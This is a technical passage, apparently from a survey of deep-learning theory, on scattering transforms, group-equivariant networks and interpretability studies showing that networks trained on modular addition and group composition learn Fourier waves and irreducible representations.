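The sizes of a signal's Fourier components are also unstable under small stretches. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) shows that stretching a signal by a small fraction $s$ shifts a component of frequency $\xi$ by about $s\,\xi$. A 1% stretch therefore shifts a component with 1,000 cycles across the picture by 10 cycles, and one with 10 cycles by only 0.1. If each component occupies a band one cycle wide, the 1,000-cycle component no longer overlaps its old band, while the 10-cycle component still mostly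 does. Two pictures that look the same to us can then have entirely different Fourier sizes in their fine detail.

A wavelet is a short wave that fades to nothing on either side. Mallat copies one wavelet at many orientations and sizes, each size half the length of the one before. Each copy responds to a range of frequencies, and halving the length doubles both the frequencies and the width of the range, so the copies divide the frequencies into octaves. A small stretch then has a small effect at every frequency, because it shifts each frequency by only a small fraction of its band. A shift of 10 cycles is 2% of the band between 512 and 1,024 cycles, and a shift of 0.1 cycles is about 1% of the band between 8 and 16 cycles.

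### The scattering transform

The convolution $x\star\psi_\lambda$ records how well a wavelet $\psi_\lambda$ matches a signal $x$ at each position, where $\lambda$ labels the wavelet's size and orientation. This response is equivariant, because it moves when the signal moves. Averaging it over positions would make it invariant, but the average is always zero because the wavelet's positive and negative parts cancel. The response therefore needs a nonlinear step before it is averaged. Mallat requires this step to commute with deformations, preserve a signal's norm and never increase the distance between two signals. Apart from a constant phase, only the modulus meets all these requirements. It keeps the strength of the response at each point and drops its phase.

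The scattering transform repeats these operations layer by layer:

1. Layer 0 averages the signal over a window of width $2^J$, which gives $x\star\phi_J$.
2. Layer 1 filters the signal with a wavelet, takes the modulus and averages, which gives $|x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\phi_J$.
3. Layer 2 takes $|x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|$ before the averaging, filters it with another wavelet, takes the modulus and averages, which gives $\bigl||x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\psi_{\lambda_2}\bigr|\star\phi_J$.

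Later layers continue in the same way. This is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, but its filters are fixed in advance rather than trained.

The second layer recovers information that averaging removes in the first. Suppose a signal contains a strong wave of 600 cycles and a weak one of 610, and one wavelet responds equally to both. The strength of its response rises and falls 10 times across the signal, like the beats between two piano strings that are slightly out of tune. If the weak wave had 650 cycles, the response would rise and fall 50 times. The average strength is the same in both cases, so the first layer's output doesn't distinguish the two signals. A second wavelet tuned to about 10 cycles does distinguish them, because it responds more strongly to the 10-cycle variation than to the 50-cycle one.

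Mallat's main theorem bounds the effect of a deformation that moves each point $u$ by a small distance $\tau(u)$. In Bruna and Mallat's simplified form, for $m$ layers,

$$\lVert S(x_\tau)-S(x)\rVert\;\le\; C\,m\,\lVert x\rVert\left(2^{-J}\max_u|\tau(u)|+\max_u|\nabla\tau(u)|\right),$$

where $x_\tau$ is the deformed signal and $C$ is a constant. The first term compares how far points move with the width of the averaging window. A shift of two pixels contributes ¼ with a window of 8 pixels and 1/16 with a window of 32. The second term measures stretching, and for a 1% stretch it is 0.01 whatever the frequency. (The full theorem has a further term for stretching that varies abruptly from place to place.) The theorem does not give the value of $C$, so it fixes how the change scales but not how large it is.

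The scattering transform is stable under stretching but not invariant to it. Mallat proves that stretching a signal by $s$ changes the output by at least about $s/2$ times the size of the signal. Bruna and Mallat want the output to change because enough deformation turns a handwritten one into a seven.

Mallat also proved that the layers together preserve the signal's total energy (the sum of its squared values), provided the wavelet meets a technical condition. Getter (2026), in *Universal Admissibility for Scattering Transforms*, knows of no wavelet in two or more dimensions for which anyone has rigorously checked that condition. Getter closes this gap by proving that energy is preserved for any set of filters that together cover all frequencies evenly and include a true average. But preserving energy does not guarantee that different pictures remain distinguishable. With the widest window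 and eight orientations, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels is reduced to about 2,000 numbers. When Mallat later reconstructed pictures from such numbers, textures kept their geometry, but a photograph of a motorcycle lost patterns important for recognising it.

### Digits, textures and photographs

Bruna and Mallat tested a two-layer scattering transform on the MNIST digits. They gave several descriptions of each image to the same standard classifier, a support vector machine, and compared the error rates with those of a trained convolutional network:

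| Description of the image | Error with 300 training images | With 5,000 | With 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 15.4% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Fourier sizes in small windows | 7.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Scattering, one layer | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0.62% |
| Scattering, two layers | 5.6% | 1.4% | 0.43% |
| Trained convolutional network | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0.53% |

The 0.43% error rate was lower than any earlier method had achieved on the original training set. Fourier magnitudes also discard phase, so the gap between 0.8% and 0.43% fits the argument about stretching. The trained network beat two-layer scattering with this classifier at only one of the eight training-set sizes tried, 10,000 images.

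The classification error on photographs of 61 materials under changing light and angle was 0.5% with one layer and 0.2% with two, against about 1.5% for the best earlier method. Bruna and Mallat also compared a natural texture with random noise that had the same Fourier spectrum. In the first layer, the squared distance between the two was no larger than the noise's own variation, but in the second it was five times as large.

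In these tasks, most of the variation within a class comes from shifts, small deformations or random texture, which is not true of pictures of objects. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) describes the translation-invariant transform as too weak for the object collections Caltech and CIFAR. Adding wavelets over rotation angles matched the accuracy of unsupervised learning, but not that of supervised networks. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) reports that a trained 20-layer residual network made a third as many errors on CIFAR as a classifier using fixed scattering.

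The gap was also large on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five best guesses. By that measure, scattering reached 65.3%, AlexNet (a trained network from 2012) 79.1%, and a 152-layer residual network 94.1%. Zarka and colleagues attribute the gap to clutter and variation in the structure of objects, which deformations cannot describe.

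### What learning had to add

Zarka and colleagues tried to close the gap with as little learning as possible. They kept the wavelets and learned a dictionary $D$ of 2,048 patterns of scattering coefficients. For the coefficients $\beta$ at each place in the picture, the network looks for a short list of dictionary patterns that roughly reproduces them:

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\lVert D\alpha-\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_m\alpha_m .$$

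A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer patterns in use. After training, only about 4% of the entries in $\alpha$ were nonzero, and the norm of the reconstruction error was about half that of the original. Yet accuracy rose to 81.0%, above AlexNet's, so much of what the dictionary discarded did little to help tell classes apart. In a network of this kind, the learned features are the dictionary patterns, and one can say exactly how the network uses them.

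Accuracy rose further, to 83.7%, when Zarka and colleagues let training freely adjust a second matrix in the steps that compute the code. But the network then no longer solved the equation above, and they had no mathematical account of what it did instead. The simpler version converged, but even there the theorem that guarantees a correct answer did not apply. The theorem requires a measure of overlap between patterns to be below 0.5, and the measured value was about 60.

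*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* added learned mixing of the channels (the separate maps that different filters produce) at each position. According to *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022), accuracy on ImageNet with this addition equalled that of an 18-layer residual network.

*Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (Guth, Zarka and Mallat, 2021) examined what the nonlinear step contributes. It compared phase collapse, in which a wavelet response loses its phase but keeps its strength, with thresholding, which suppresses weak responses and is how many researchers think of a ReLU. An 11-layer network with phase collapse performed as well as the 18-layer residual network, while networks that thresholded the responses but preserved their phase did significantly worse. Guth notes that the phase-collapse network learned only the channel mixing, not spatial filters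 or constants.

This intervention shows that a network can reach that accuracy without learning its spatial filters, but not that an ordinary residual network, which does learn them, works by collapsing phases.

The channel mixing is still learned and also needs explaining. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) treats the weights of each hidden unit as a random draw from a distribution that training has shaped. In trained networks the covariance of these weights typically has low rank, meaning that the weights vary along few directions. If the weights of a layer with 1,000 inputs varied along only 10 directions, the layer's output would not depend on the other 990, however many units it had. Those 10 directions would be the reproducible features, while the response of any one unit would depend partly on the random draw.

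In the simplest version of the rainbow model, the distributions are Gaussian, and their covariances completely determine the network's output. This resembles the adaptive-kernel theories described earlier. The Gaussian version is too restrictive for trained networks in general, but it holds approximately for architectures that build in prior knowledge and limit what the weights can learn.

### Symmetries beyond shifts and rotations

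In *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016), Mallat proposed that trained layers linearise richer transformations, much as wavelets linearise deformations. A transformation $g$ is a symmetry of a task if it leaves the right answer unchanged, $f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$. Most useful symmetries are local, meaning that only small transformations preserve the answer. A layer linearises such a symmetry if these small transformations change the hidden activity along nearly straight lines. A later layer can then remove the change by ignoring those directions.

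The proposed mechanism takes two layers. Suppose a layer has the same edge filter in eight orientations. When the picture turns by one eighth of a half-turn, the activity rotates with it and also passes from each orientation to the next. A complicated change to the pixels has become a simple shift along the list of channels. The next layer can average along that list, just as a scattering network averages over positions. In symbols, the first of these layers satisfies

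$$g\cdot\rho(Wx)=\rho\bigl(W(\bar g\cdot x)\bigr),$$

where $\rho$ is the nonlinear function, $\bar g$ is the transformation of the layer's input and $g$ is the matching movement of channels and positions.

Each layer can add new transformations to those that earlier layers handle. In Mallat's scheme, these begin with shifts and rotations, or changes of pitch for sound, and end with changes such as turning one style of chair into another. Contraction alone would eventually merge different classes. Mallat therefore supposes that examples close to a boundary between classes activate separate groups of channels, and that later layers average within groups but not between them. These channels become more specialised with depth, which would explain why some deep units respond to one kind of object in many forms.

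An earlier paper by Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks*, argues that a network's wiring determines which group it can become invariant to, while the trained filters determine how that group acts on the input. The paper also explains why invariance alone does not justify depth. Any smooth one-parameter family of transformations that preserves the signal's energy becomes a set of phase changes in a suitable basis, as shifts do in the Fourier basis, and one layer and a modulus can remove these phase changes. Depth becomes useful when the network must also handle deformations, or several groups in turn.

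Mallat's proposal concerns hidden features but makes few predictions about them. Mallat proves that if the symmetries build up as described, each layer must be a convolution over the symmetries before it. General networks need not satisfy that condition, except for shifts. Training adjusts the filters directly, and nobody computes the groups, which Mallat describes as a "mathematical ghost behind filters". He calls the whole account "only a framework". Nobody has written down a group that changes one style of chair into another, so it's hard to say what measurement would count against the account.

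### Small patches and many layers

Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, extended Mallat's stability bound to a model closer to an ordinary convolutional network. Each layer takes small patches of the layer below, compares them through a kernel and averages the results over neighbouring positions. The stretching term in their bound grows as the patch size to the power $d+1$, where $d$ is 2 for images, so doubling the width of the patches makes it eight times as large. The shift term shrinks as the final layer gets coarser, and coarseness usually grows exponentially with depth. They therefore recommend the smallest possible patches, such as 3 by 3 pixels, and as many layers as the desired invariance requires. They also find that invariance alone requires averaging over a group only at the last layer,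 and that averaging at several scales mainly improves stability.

A learned function $f$ comes in through the inequality

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\lVert f\rVert\;\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\rVert,$$

where $\Phi$ is the fixed description that the kernel gives. If the norm $\lVert f\rVert$ is small, the predictions are as stable as the description. The same norm limits the gap between training and test error, so stability and generalisation are linked. The functions covered include a large class of convolutional networks with smooth activation functions.

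Like other theories of fixed kernels, the analysis cannot predict which features training will produce. For ReLU networks, Bietti and Mairal obtain a weaker result that depends on the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input. These factors multiply, so ten layers that can each double a distance can together increase it by a factor of up to 1,024. The result by itself implies nothing about generalisation.

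### Orbits and stabilisers

Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, a group that included the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, had a different way of removing a transformation. They consider an image's orbit, the set of all its transformed versions. A system stores a template $t$ together with the template's own orbit, for example by watching an object turn. It then compares a new image $I$ with every stored version. For rotations and similar transformations,

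$$\langle gI,t\rangle=\langle I,g^{-1}t\rangle,$$

so transforming the image only changes the order of the results. Their distribution stays the same.

Suppose four lamps in a circle are each lit (1) or unlit (0), and a pattern of lamps is compared with the template (1, 2, 0, 0) in each of its four rotations by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. Two neighbouring lit lamps, (1, 1, 0, 0), give 3, 1, 0 and 2. Rotating the pattern to (0, 1, 1, 0) gives 2, 3, 1 and 0, the same numbers in another order. Two opposite lit lamps, (1, 0, 1, 0), give 1, 2, 1 and 2. The distribution of these values distinguishes neighbouring lamps from opposite ones, even though the average is 1.5 for all three patterns.

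Anselmi and colleagues prove that such distributions can identify an image up to the transformation. They conjecture that this greatly reduces the number of labelled examples a learner needs, which they had proved only in specific cases. The follow-up *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) notes that invariance follows almost directly from averaging over the group, while showing that different images stay distinct requires a new probabilistic argument. It leaves a rigorous theory of many layers for later. The theory is meant to describe the visual cortex as much as machines, and it concerns learning from unlabelled experience, not how gradient descent changes a classifier's weights.

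*Why Does Unsupervised Deep Learning Work?* (2014), by Arnab Paul and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, uses orbits to explain pretraining, the layer-by-layer method that built the stacks of RBMs described earlier. Their theory relies on the fact that, in a finite group, the size of a pattern's orbit times the size of its stabiliser equals the size of the group. The stabiliser is the set of transformations that leave the pattern unchanged. For example, a 12-hour clock has twelve whole-hour shifts. Lamps at 3, 6, 9 and 12 have four shifts in their stabiliser and three patterns in their orbit, while a single lamp has one shift in its stabiliser and twelve patterns in its orbit.

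*A Group Theoretic Perspective on Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2015) treats a learned feature as a transformation that leaves the input unchanged, since pretraining aims to reproduce the input. On this view, training is a search that stops when it finds a stabiliser. A large stabiliser is easier to find and corresponds to a small orbit, so the paper concludes that networks learn the simplest features first.

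The counting rule alone does not establish this argument. Neural networks do not in general form a group, so Paul and Venkatasubramanian work with "shadow" groups that approximate them. The size of a target matters most in a random search, whereas gradient descent follows a slope that depends on the data and the starting weights. A feature with a small orbit is simple only relative to the chosen group.

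### Symmetry by design

Engineers can also build a symmetry into a network instead of hoping that training will find it. In 2016 Taco Cohen and Max Welling extended convolution from shifts to other groups. For a function $f$ and a filter $k$ on a finite group, *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2020) gives the definition as

$$(f*k)(g)=\sum_u f(gu^{-1})\,k(u).$$

On a clock face, $gu^{-1}$ is the hour $g-u$, so group convolution is ordinary convolution. For shifts and quarter-turns of a picture, the network applies each filter in four orientations, producing four maps. Turning the picture by 90 degrees turns each map by 90 degrees and moves it to the next orientation. The four orientations share weights, so the network does not have to learn a separate edge detector for each.

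A linear layer is equivariant to shifts, meaning that shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, only if it is a convolution. On a 12-hour clock, for example, a general linear layer has 144 weights, one from each input hour to each output hour. Equivariance requires the weight from 3 to 5 to equal the weight from 4 to 6, and so on round the clock. This leaves only 12 different weights, which form a convolution. Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, prove more generally that a feedforward network is equivariant to a compact group (which includes every finite group) if and only if each layer is a generalised convolution.

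A designer can use the theorem to build an equivariant network. The theorem doesn't imply that a network without the constraint will learn the symmetry from examples, which has to be measured. An invariant output also doesn't imply that the hidden layers are convolutions, because the theorem assumes that the group acts on every layer by moving activity between units in a specified way.

A network's output can be invariant to swapping its inputs even when no rearrangement of its hidden units matches the swap in every case. A network that computes exclusive or is an example. Suppose its three hidden units respond to "the first input is on", "both are on" and "only the second is on", and its output is the first unit minus the second plus the third. The output is correct for every input, so swapping the inputs never changes it. When only one input is on, the swap exchanges the hidden activity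 patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so a matching rearrangement would have to exchange the first and third units. But when both inputs are on, the swap leaves the hidden activity at (1, 1, 0), while exchanging those units would change it to (0, 1, 1).

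## Networks that learn the irreducible representations of a group

Mallat's proposal is hard to test because nobody knows all the symmetries of photographs. Some small tasks avoid this difficulty because they consist of composing elements of a known group. Modular addition is the most studied. Researchers have analyzed networks trained on it and found the waves around the clock face described earlier in both the weights and the hidden activity.

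### Adding with waves

To add $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$, a network can treat each number as an angle and add the angles. For a frequency $k$, write $w=2\pi k/p$. The calculation has three steps:

1. Look up $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$.
2. Multiply them to find the combined angle: $\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$ and $\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$.
3. Give every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc$.

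The score is 1 when $c$ is the right answer, and for a prime $p$ it is lower for every other $c$. Adding $p$ to the sum only adds whole turns to the angle, so the network needs no separate step to take the remainder. Tables of weights are enough for the first and third steps, but the second needs multiplication. Hidden units can multiply if they square their inputs, since $(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2=4xy$.

Take $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, so that the right answer is 1. With frequency 1, the first step gives −0.90 and 0.43 for the number 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5. The second step combines these into 0.62 and 0.78, which is the position of 1 on the circle. The scores are then as follows:

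| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads the runners-up, its neighbours 0 and 2, by only 0.38. Frequency 2 gives those neighbours lower scores and makes 4 and 5 the runners-up instead, so adding the two frequencies' scores raises the lead to 1.60. Adding frequency 3 as well brings every wrong answer's score to −0.5 and the lead to 3.5.

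### A transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a trained network works this way. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The transformer's attention layer carries information about $a$ and $b$ to the position where the answer appears, and a hidden layer of 512 ReLUs processes it there.

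The network stores each of the 113 numbers as a list of 128 values. Nanda and colleagues treated each position in the list as a function of the number, repeating every 113, and split it into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later layers made significant use of five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They then found that the weights from the hidden units to the 113 answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The hidden activity along the ten matching directions closely followed $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, which explained 93% to 98% of its variance. In 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

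Interventions confirmed that the network depends on these waves. Its loss was $2.4\times10^{-7}$, and this halved when Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the hidden activity. When they removed those directions and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other single frequency did no harm.

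The network grokked. Its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then jumped. To see what happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues measured two quantities throughout training. The restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the five frequencies the trained network uses. The excluded loss is the loss when those five are removed, and they calculated it on the training data to see how far the network relied on memorised answers.

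| Stage | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During the middle stage, the network came to rely on waves even for sums it had already memorised, although neither training nor test loss changed. The wave solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes what remains of the memorised answers. Test accuracy doesn't jump until this last step. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and with enough training data they generalised as soon as they fitted the training set.

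This explains the delay, which Rubin and colleagues' equilibrium theory leaves out. It also shows that the network changes gradually inside, whether or not one calls grokking a phase transition. But calculating either loss requires knowing the final frequencies, so the curves can be computed only after training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Matrices in place of waves

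In many groups the order of composition matters. Turning a triangle by 120 degrees and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first. Single angles cannot capture this, because adding angles gives the same total in either order, but matrices can. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the wave algorithm to any finite group by replacing the waves with an irrep $\rho$. The network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

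$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity, which has the largest trace of any matrix in the irrep. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$ the trace is $2\cos\theta$, so on a clock face this is the wave algorithm again.

The triangle has six symmetries: doing nothing, two rotations and three flips. Written as 2 by 2 matrices, they have traces of 2, −1 and 0 respectively, so the right answer scores 2, which is 2 more than the next highest score. Another irrep, called the sign, uses single numbers: 1 for doing nothing and for rotations, and −1 for flips. Used alone, the sign can only narrow the answer down to three of the six symmetries.

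The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in most detail had 128 hidden units and learned to compose rearrangements of five objects, which form a group with 120 elements and seven irreps. The trained network used two of these, the sign irrep and the standard irrep, which consists of 4 by 4 matrices. Their traces together explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The lookup tables varied in only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 by 4 matrices. Seven hidden units handled the sign, 119 handled the standard irrep and two were always off.

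In the units for the standard irrep, the product $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11% of the variance, and most of the rest depended on $a$ alone or $b$ alone. Removing the product raised the loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, while removing the other components did not change the loss. The product's share of the variance therefore understated its importance.

They repeated the analysis on seven groups, training both a feedforward network and a transformer four times on each group. Averaged over the four runs, the irreps that the networks used explained at least 93% of the variance in the tables of weights, and removing the product terms always ruined performance. They conclude that all their networks carry out this algorithm. The evidence is weaker for clocks than for permutations. In transformers trained on a 118-hour clock, keeping only the predicted components raised the average loss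 from $1.7\times10^{-7}$ to 0.25, so other components must have contributed. Other researchers have since interpreted some of these networks differently.

### The largest margin

Finding waves in a network does not explain why training produced them, since other weights can do the same sums. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct a network that gets every sum right with weights that mix many frequencies. They argue that training avoids such solutions because their margin is smaller. The margin is the smallest lead, across all the sums, that the right answer has over the best wrong answer when the total size of the weights is fixed. An earlier theorem shows that if a very weak penalty on large weights is added to the usual classification loss, the weights that minimise the total come close to the largest possible margin.

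Morwani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every network with the largest possible margin uses waves. Each hidden unit has a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit. The conditions are:

- The network has one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ units, which square their inputs and have no constants.
- The data include every possible sum.
- The total size of the weights is measured by cubing the length of each unit's list of weights and adding up the cubes. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares.

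To see why one frequency per unit is best, let a unit have weights $u_a$ for the first number, $v_b$ for the second and $w_c$ for the answer, so that it adds $(u_a+v_b)^2w_c$ to the score of $c$. Averaged over all sums, the amount by which it raises the right answer above the average answer is proportional to

$$\sum_{k\neq 0} U_kV_kW_k\cos(\alpha_k+\beta_k-\gamma_k).$$

Here $U_k$, $V_k$ and $W_k$ are the strengths of frequency $k$ in the three sets of weights, and $\alpha_k$, $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are its phases. The sum is largest when the output phase equals the two input phases added together and all the strength is in one frequency. If a unit divides its power equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to $1/\sqrt2$ of its full value, and the sum falls to $2\times(1/\sqrt2)^3$, or 71%, of its value with one frequency.

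But the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, not the average one, so the units' combined output has to give every wrong answer the same score. In the example with $p=7$, this happened once all three frequencies were present, which is why the theorem requires every frequency.

In an experiment with addition modulo 71, a network that met the theorem's conditions on its units and penalty reached the predicted margin, and each of its units used a single frequency. The units of a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay also used single frequencies, although the theorem does not cover that network. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied fits the theorem less well, because it used only five of the 56 frequencies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), feedforward networks with one hidden layer find all the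 frequencies, while transformers find far fewer.

The rearrangements of five objects raise another difficulty. The trace of a standard matrix is the number of objects left in place minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer, a swap of two objects, scores 2. Multiplying the standard irrep by the sign gives another irrep, for which the best wrong answer scores only 1. This second irrep has the larger margin, and Chughtai and colleagues confirm that it performs better for weights of the same total size. Yet in 50 training runs their networks learned the standard irrep more often. The largest margin belongs to the best possible weights, which training may not reach.

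### Waves from invariance

A different explanation makes no reference to training. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, prove that certain networks must have irreps as their weights if their output is invariant to a finite group. For a clock face the argument is short. Suppose a unit with complex weights $W_h$ receives a pattern $x_h$ and gives the output

$$\Bigl|\sum_h W_h\,x_h\Bigr|.$$

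This output, taken over every pattern, determines the weights except for one overall phase. If rotating the pattern never changes the output, then rotating the weights doesn't either, so the rotated weights can differ from the original ones only by a phase. A one-hour shift therefore multiplies all the weights by the same phase, which means they form a wave.

The general theorem also assumes that the function a network computes determines its weights up to a kind of rotation. It further assumes that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the weights in reverse, and that each component of the weights is rich enough to produce every matrix of its size. Each component is then an irrep multiplied by a fixed matrix. If the weights are also orthonormal, they together form the group's complete Fourier transform. Marchetti and colleagues also prove that one can recover the group's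 whole composition table from the weights even if the network is only approximately invariant, and they recovered it from a network they had trained to be invariant.

The theorem holds for any loss and any training method, as long as the trained network is invariant. But ordinary networks need not satisfy its conditions, since very different weights can compute the same function, as networks A and B did for exclusive or. Addition also differs from an invariant task, because the output has to change when $a$ increases by 1.

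### One irrep at a time

Two papers from 2026 track how the weights change during training. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that compose $m$ elements in sequence, so modular addition is the case $m=2$. The inputs can be more general than simple labels. An encoding $x$ assigns a number to each element of the group, and for each element it composes, the network receives these numbers rearranged according to that element. On a clock, for example, the encoding could be the brightness of a lamp at each hour, and the input for hour 5 would be that pattern shifted by five hours.

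The analysis assumes:

- two layers of weights, with hidden units that apply a polynomial of degree $m$;
- starting weights that are almost zero;
- the squared error, averaged over all possible sequences;
- an encoding with an average of zero.

Near zero, the units barely affect the output. Each one slowly turns towards the feature that would best reduce the remaining error. When a unit gets there it grows abruptly, the loss drops, and the remaining units start again on the error that is left. The loss curve therefore looks like a staircase. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the next irrep learned is the one with the largest value of

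$$\frac{\lVert\hat x[\rho]\rVert^{\,m+1}}{(C_\rho\,n_\rho)^{(m-1)/2}},$$

where $\lVert\hat x[\rho]\rVert$ is the strength of irrep $\rho$ in the encoding and $n_\rho$ is the size of its matrices. $C_\rho$ is 1 if the irrep can do without complex numbers and 2 otherwise. To extend the proof from one step to the whole staircase, they have to assume that units keep to their irrep once they have grown. In their experiments this was approximately true, and more so with smaller starting weights.

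For addition on a clock with an odd number of hours, every frequency has the same denominator, so the order in which the network learns the frequencies depends only on the encoding. A wave twice as strong scores eight times as high. Changing the encoding should therefore change the order. In the reported experiments, on both clocks and groups in which the order of combining elements matters, networks learned the irreps in the predicted order. Marchetti and colleagues chose encodings in which the irreps had well-separated strengths, and they say that clean staircases appear more reliably when the irreps with small matrices are also the strongest.

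The formula also gives higher scores to smaller matrices, and their advantage grows with sequence length. If all irreps are equally strong, the triangle's 2 by 2 matrices score 71% as high as its sign for sequences of two elements, but only 25% as high for sequences of five. When networks were trained on the triangle with sequences of two to five elements, the delay between learning the sign and learning the matrices grew with length, as the formula predicts. The delays are not strictly comparable, because the learning rate and the size of the starting weights also differed between lengths.

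Tests with different activation functions supported the theory, which for $m$ elements requires a term of degree $m$ in the function's expansion around zero. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has no squared term, and GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, has no cubic term. When the required term was missing (tanh with two elements, GELU with three), networks seemed to learn several irreps at once. When it was present (tanh with three elements, GELU with two), they learned the irreps in about the predicted order, as they did with ReLU.

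Two layers are an expensive way to compose long sequences. When the hidden units raise their input to the power $m$, a perfect solution on a clock with $|G|$ hours is possible with

$$(m+1)\,2^{m-1}\left\lfloor\frac{|G|}{2}\right\rfloor$$

hidden units. For ten hours that is 30 units for two elements and 1,120 for six. In 2,205 training runs, over 21 clock sizes, 21 widths and five sequence lengths, the width needed for success grew roughly as this formula predicts. A recurrent network, which applies the same layer once for each new element, needs no extra width for longer sequences. Marchetti and colleagues prove this by constructing the weights. They have only partial evidence that training finds them.

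### A proof for single units

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for two elements what the staircase theory partly assumes. The hidden units also square their inputs, and training again covers the complete composition table, but the inputs are simple labels and the network is trained with the standard classification loss. Each unit's three sets of weights start in random directions and keep a fixed length, while a separate scale factor, small and constant at first, multiplies the unit's output. With probability 1, every unit ends up with a single irrep, together with its complex conjugate if that is different.

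The proof treats training as a climb on a surface whose height is the sum of products shown above, with matrices in place of single strengths. He and colleagues classify every critical point of this surface. Training can reach some of them only from special starting points, which random weights have no chance of hitting. Others have at least one direction that leads uphill, so training almost never stops there. At all the remaining points, the unit has a single irrep. Choromanska and colleagues also sorted critical points in their spin-glass theory, but they could only conjecture where training would stop.

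The theorem also implies that when a unit learns a 3 by 3 irrep, the matrix in each set of weights has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, even though nine numbers are available. Waves cannot show this restriction. The output matrix is also proportional to the product of the two input matrices, which generalises the rule that phases add.

He and colleagues tested this on a group of 21 elements with both single-number and 3 by 3 irreps. Each of the 20 units they display converged to one irrep and its conjugate. The matrices approached rank one, and accuracy reached 100%. The scale factors had stayed small, so the loss was still high. It fell towards zero in a second stage, in which only the scale factors changed.

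The small scale factor makes the proof possible by keeping all the output scores close to zero, where a much simpler expression approximates the loss. The theorem describes training on that simpler loss for an unlimited time, but He and colleagues show that the true training path stays close to the simplified one only for a limited time.

Under some extra conditions, the theory predicts that for groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, the units in a very wide network spread evenly over all frequencies and phases. The correct answer then has the highest score, but two false peaks, half as high, appear at $2a$ and $2b$. For $3+5$ modulo 7, these are at 6 and 3. A network of 1,024 units trained on a group equivalent to a 15-hour clock showed the predicted even spread.

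Which frequency a unit learns depends on chance. If its phases are aligned from the start, the unit learns the frequency that happens to be strongest in its initial weights, and the others decay exponentially. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) had already described this for ordinary modular addition, calling it a lottery ticket.

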